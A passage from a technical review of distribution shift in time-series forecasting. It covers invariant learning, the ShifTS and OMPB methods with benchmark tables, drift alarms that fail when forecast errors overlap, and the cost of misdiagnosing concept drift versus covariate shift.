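These methods need a stable relation between the recorded inputs and the target. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that an unrecorded factor can leave none. Suppose y = x − 3u, where u is unrecorded. In one environment, u is 0 and both x and y lie around 0. In another, u is 10, x lies around 10 and y lies around −20. Within each environment, y rises by 1 for each unit of x, but a line fitted to the pooled data falls by about 2.

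In a simulation of this kind, ordinary training learned the wrong direction, and IRM, VREx and GroupDRO behaved similarly. Adding the environment's mean, standard deviation and quantiles of x to the inputs recovered the right direction, because these statistics carry information about u. Adding a recorded variable related to u helped more. The window mean gave the model similar information for the series whose level c jumped from 0 to 5. In both cases, the fix was to give the model more information about the environment, which invariant methods try to remove.

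Forecasting has the added problem that time series have no labelled environments. *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (2024) argues that the general methods should not be applied directly to forecasting, and introduces a version for time series called FOIL. It reports MSE improvements of up to 85%.

### ShifTS, a test of combined remedies

ShifTS (Zhao et al., ICLR 2026) uses RevIN to handle changes in level and scale, and also searches for stable patterns in outside variables. It is the most direct test so far of whether a second remedy helps after normalisation.

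The search uses the outside variables in both the look-back window and the horizon. Suppose flu cases follow cold weather by two weeks and the horizon is 24 weeks. The useful stretch of temperatures then starts two weeks before the horizon, so two of its values are known and 22 lie in the future. ShifTS handles this in five steps:

1. During training, when the future values are available, cut the window and horizon of each outside variable into all overlapping slices as long as the horizon. A window of 96 steps and a horizon of 96 give 97 slices.
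2. Learn a weight for each slice, set the weights below average to zero, and rescale the rest. The weighted sum of the slices is the surrogate feature.
3. Normalise the past values and train the backbone to predict both the target and the surrogate feature.
4. Pass the predicted surrogate feature through a small network and add the result to the target forecast.
5. Denormalise.

The training loss is the error on the target plus the error on the surrogate feature.

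Zhao and colleagues compared ShifTS with other methods on Crossformer, a transformer that does not normalise its windows. The table gives the MSE, averaged over four horizons. ILI contains weekly data on patients with flu-like illness. For the methods that need environments, the researchers cut the training period into equal segments, except for EIIL, which infers the environments itself.

| Method | ILI | Exchange | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
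|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossformer alone | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| GroupDRO | 2.285 | 0.821 | 0.278 | 1.150 |
| VREx | 2.285 | 0.821 | 0.314 | 1.142 |
| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| EIIL | 2.036 | 0.822 | 0.212 | 1.122 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| SAN | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| IRM with RevIN | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
| FOIL | 0.735 | 0.497 | 0.081 | 0.206 |
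| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

On ILI, RevIN alone cut the error by 78%, while the invariant methods alone left it between 2.0 and 2.3. ShifTS reduced the error to 0.668, 18% below RevIN's, but RevIN accounts for about 95% of the total improvement. On the other datasets, ShifTS's error was lower than RevIN's by 1% on Exchange, 11% on ETTh1 and 5% on ETTh2. Adding IRM to RevIN made almost no difference on any of them. Most of the apparent failure to generalise was therefore due to changes in level and scale.

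The gains were also moderate on backbones that already normalise their windows. ShifTS reduced PatchTST's MSE by 5–21%, depending on the dataset, and iTransformer's by 5–15%. Replacing RevIN with SAN inside ShifTS lowered the Exchange error from 0.470 to 0.407, but SAN alone reached 0.415.

In the ablation, which used exchange rates at a horizon of 96 steps, the full method had the lowest error with all three backbones. For Crossformer, removing RevIN did more harm than removing the search for stable patterns. For PatchTST and iTransformer, removing the search did more harm, but the version without RevIN still used the backbone's own instance normalisation. It differed from the full method mainly in the affine layer, which has almost no effect. Only the Crossformer results therefore show how well the search works without normalisation, and there it helped much less than normalisation did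 without the search.

It is uncertain whether the remaining gain comes from handling concept drift. *Black-Mamba* (2026) checked real forecasting datasets for concept drift by training one model on the first period and another on the first half of a later window, then comparing them on the second half of that window. It classified only Exchange and Traffic as having material concept drift, and ETTh1 as weak or inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues had left out Traffic because they considered it nearly stationary. The check can also indicate concept drift when only the inputs have shifted. For example, if the data follow y = x² and the model is a straight line, a line fitted to the new range of x beats one fitted to the old range, even though the mapping has not changed.

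Zhao and colleagues found that ShifTS helped more where the outside variables in the forecast horizon shared more information with the target (p = 0.012). One would expect this if the method simply makes better use of those variables, whether or not anything has drifted.

The main limit of ShifTS is that it needs stable relations. Its slice weights are fixed after training, and the training loss doesn't compare one period with another, so a pattern can get a high weight by being strong on average even if it varies between periods. If a pandemic breaks the link between cold weather and flu, a ShifTS model that isn't retrained will keep using that link. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

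### Restraining updates with a certificate

A system that updates itself after deployment needs some protection against bad updates. Huang and colleagues (not the team behind ADAPT-Z) add a small correction to a frozen forecast z:

ŷ = z + s · (Wz + b)

The gate s lies between 0 and 1. With W and b near zero, or the gate nearly closed, the forecast stays close to the frozen one. The method, OMPB, learns a probability distribution over W and b instead of single values, and penalises updates with a certificate. This is a computable part of a theoretical bound on the error under the new conditions, and it has three terms:

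1. the average error on a stored set of old labelled windows;
2. a complexity term, which grows as the distribution over W and b moves away from its starting point;
3. half of a mismatch term, which compares how much five corrections drawn from that distribution disagree on recent inputs with how much they disagree on old ones.

Each update minimises the certificate plus the error on the newest labelled forecast, so the certificate penalises large corrections but never switches updates on or off.

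The full bound has a fourth term for a change in the mapping, which Huang and colleagues leave out because it cannot be computed without new labels. As a result, the mismatch term may stay the same when only the mapping has changed. The first term even penalises the right correction. In the solar town, the old windows give a target of 60 after a 50-megawatt morning, while the new label is 35. With two squared errors of equal weight and no other penalty, the forecast that minimises the total is 47.5.

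In the main experiments, OMPB had the lowest errors in almost every comparison, but it received each forecast's complete label after one step, which is leakage. Huang and colleagues also tested longer delays. The table gives the MSE:

| Test | Frozen model | Labels after 1 step | After half a horizon | After a full horizon | After two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another transformer station, 96 hours | 8.91 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 2.78 |
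| Flu during COVID-19, 48 weeks | 4.22 | 2.64 | 2.88 | 4.95 | 8.76 |
| Weather in New York after training on Miami, 96 hours | 2.01 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 2.39 |

With a delay of a full horizon, the shortest possible in deployment, OMPB still improved forecasts on two of the three tests, but it worsened them on the flu test, the one meant to represent concept drift. The largest gain was on the transformer data, where the starting model was weak. OMPB's correction brought its MSE to 1.14, but a different frozen backbone had a slightly lower MSE of 1.02 on the same data.

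### Why a system should not monitor only its own corrections

Another protection is an alarm that resets the corrector when its errors look abnormal. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied systems that use the same errors to train the corrector and run the alarm. The alarm ranks each new error among earlier ones and accumulates evidence when the ranks are unusual. In the classical version of this test, if nothing has changed, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20.

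This guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Forecast errors generally break this condition. Two 96-step forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 true values, so a single storm can raise dozens of errors in a row, and the test counts each one as new evidence.

Han and colleagues isolated this effect in simulations with no drift and a scorer that knew the true parameters. The evidence crossed the threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no labels, but in 58 or 59 when successive forecasts shared labels, as they do in practice. Using only every 96th forecast, so that no labels overlapped, restored the guarantee for this scorer, but not for a corrector that is still learning.

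The experiments on real data used a Kalman filter, a close relative of recursive least squares, to correct three frozen foundation models on five datasets. The alarm went off in all 135 runs on clean data. One response was to reset the filter's uncertainty, which lets the next few labels almost overwrite the weights. When labels arrived immediately, resetting after a brief disturbance in the weather data caused runaway errors in two of the three models.

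Correction can also hide a lasting change from a detector that monitors the corrected errors. After an artificial change, a detector that used the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and raised none in the matching clean runs. The same detector never raised an alarm when it used the corrected errors, because the corrector had absorbed the change. Running the frozen model alongside the corrected one is therefore worthwhile, both to detect drift and to check that correction still helps. With feedback that would be available in deployment, the corrected forecasts were worse than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 comparisons. This result covers only one corrector and one horizon, and ORCA, another team's method, improved on the frozen models in all 12 comparisons outside the weather data.

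### The order of steps when both kinds of drift occur

Real drift is often mixed, and some remedies change what the others have to do. A sensible order is:

1. Look for faults such as a new sensor, a changed unit or a different way of extracting a variable, and correct them at the source.
2. Remove changes of level and scale, if the outputs move with the inputs.
3. When enough outcomes have matured, compare the old and new losses on inputs that occur in both periods, as in the example of groups A and B. If the periods share few inputs, collect outcomes for the new ones.
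4. If the mapping has changed, look for an unrecorded variable that explains it.
5. If no such variable is available, learn a correction from recent outcomes and keep the frozen model for comparison.

Adjusting for level and scale first makes the correction simpler. Suppose the town has grown, and solar panels have cut its afternoon load from 1.2 to 0.7 times its morning load. Morning loads of 60, 70 and 80 megawatts are now followed by afternoon loads of 42, 49 and 56. A model that never saw morning loads above 60 might forecast 72 for all three afternoons, which would need correction factors of 0.58, 0.68 and 0.78. A model that extends its old rule to higher levels forecasts 72, 84 and 96, and a single factor of 0.58 corrects all three. But for the car park, normalising first would turn a harmless change in the inputs into concept drift, so the second step also needs a check against recent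 outcomes.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measured the consequences of errors in both directions. The study used a monitor that trains two classifiers to tell old cases from recent ones, one on the inputs alone and the other on both inputs and outcomes. If the outcomes make the two periods easier to tell apart, the mapping from inputs to outcomes has changed. If the inputs alone separate the periods almost perfectly, the monitor labels them not comparable, because no data could then show whether the mapping is the same.

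Oda compared five policies on artificial data streams. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with ten runs per stream:

| Policy | A threshold in the rule changed | The whole rule changed | Only the inputs changed | New labels used when only the inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 86.7 | 60.4 | 89.4 | none |
| Reweight after every alarm | 86.7 | 60.4 | 89.4 | none |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7 | 86.2 | 89.6 | 2,000 |
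| Retrain only if the monitor reports a changed mapping | 91.7 | 86.2 | 89.4 | none |
| Retrain once, at the known moment of a changed mapping | 92.3 | 84.6 | 89.4 | none |

Treating a changed mapping as covariate shift lowered accuracy by 5 points in one stream and 26 in the other. Mistaking covariate shift for a changed mapping used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 points. If labels are cheap and plentiful, retraining on weak evidence is therefore better than missing a changed mapping.

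The second mistake does more harm when recent data are scarce. In a linear model with 50 weights and a noise variance of 1, estimating the weights from n examples adds an excess error of about 50/n. Replacing 10,000 old examples with 500 recent ones raises this from 0.005 to about 0.1. If the mapping has not changed, the lender or hospital has discarded good data for no benefit. An online corrector that learns from late labels can do even more harm, as the audit of adapters showed.

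When labels arrive late, the more harmful mistake is the more likely one at first. In Oda's test, the monitor took 1,300 cases to detect a changed mapping without the added delay, 2,300 when labels were delayed by 1,000 cases, and 3,300 when they were delayed by 2,000. It detected input changes equally quickly in all three cases, because that needs no labels. In mixed drift, the first alarm will therefore often point to covariate shift alone, and someone has to repeat the diagnosis once the outcomes from the same period arrive.
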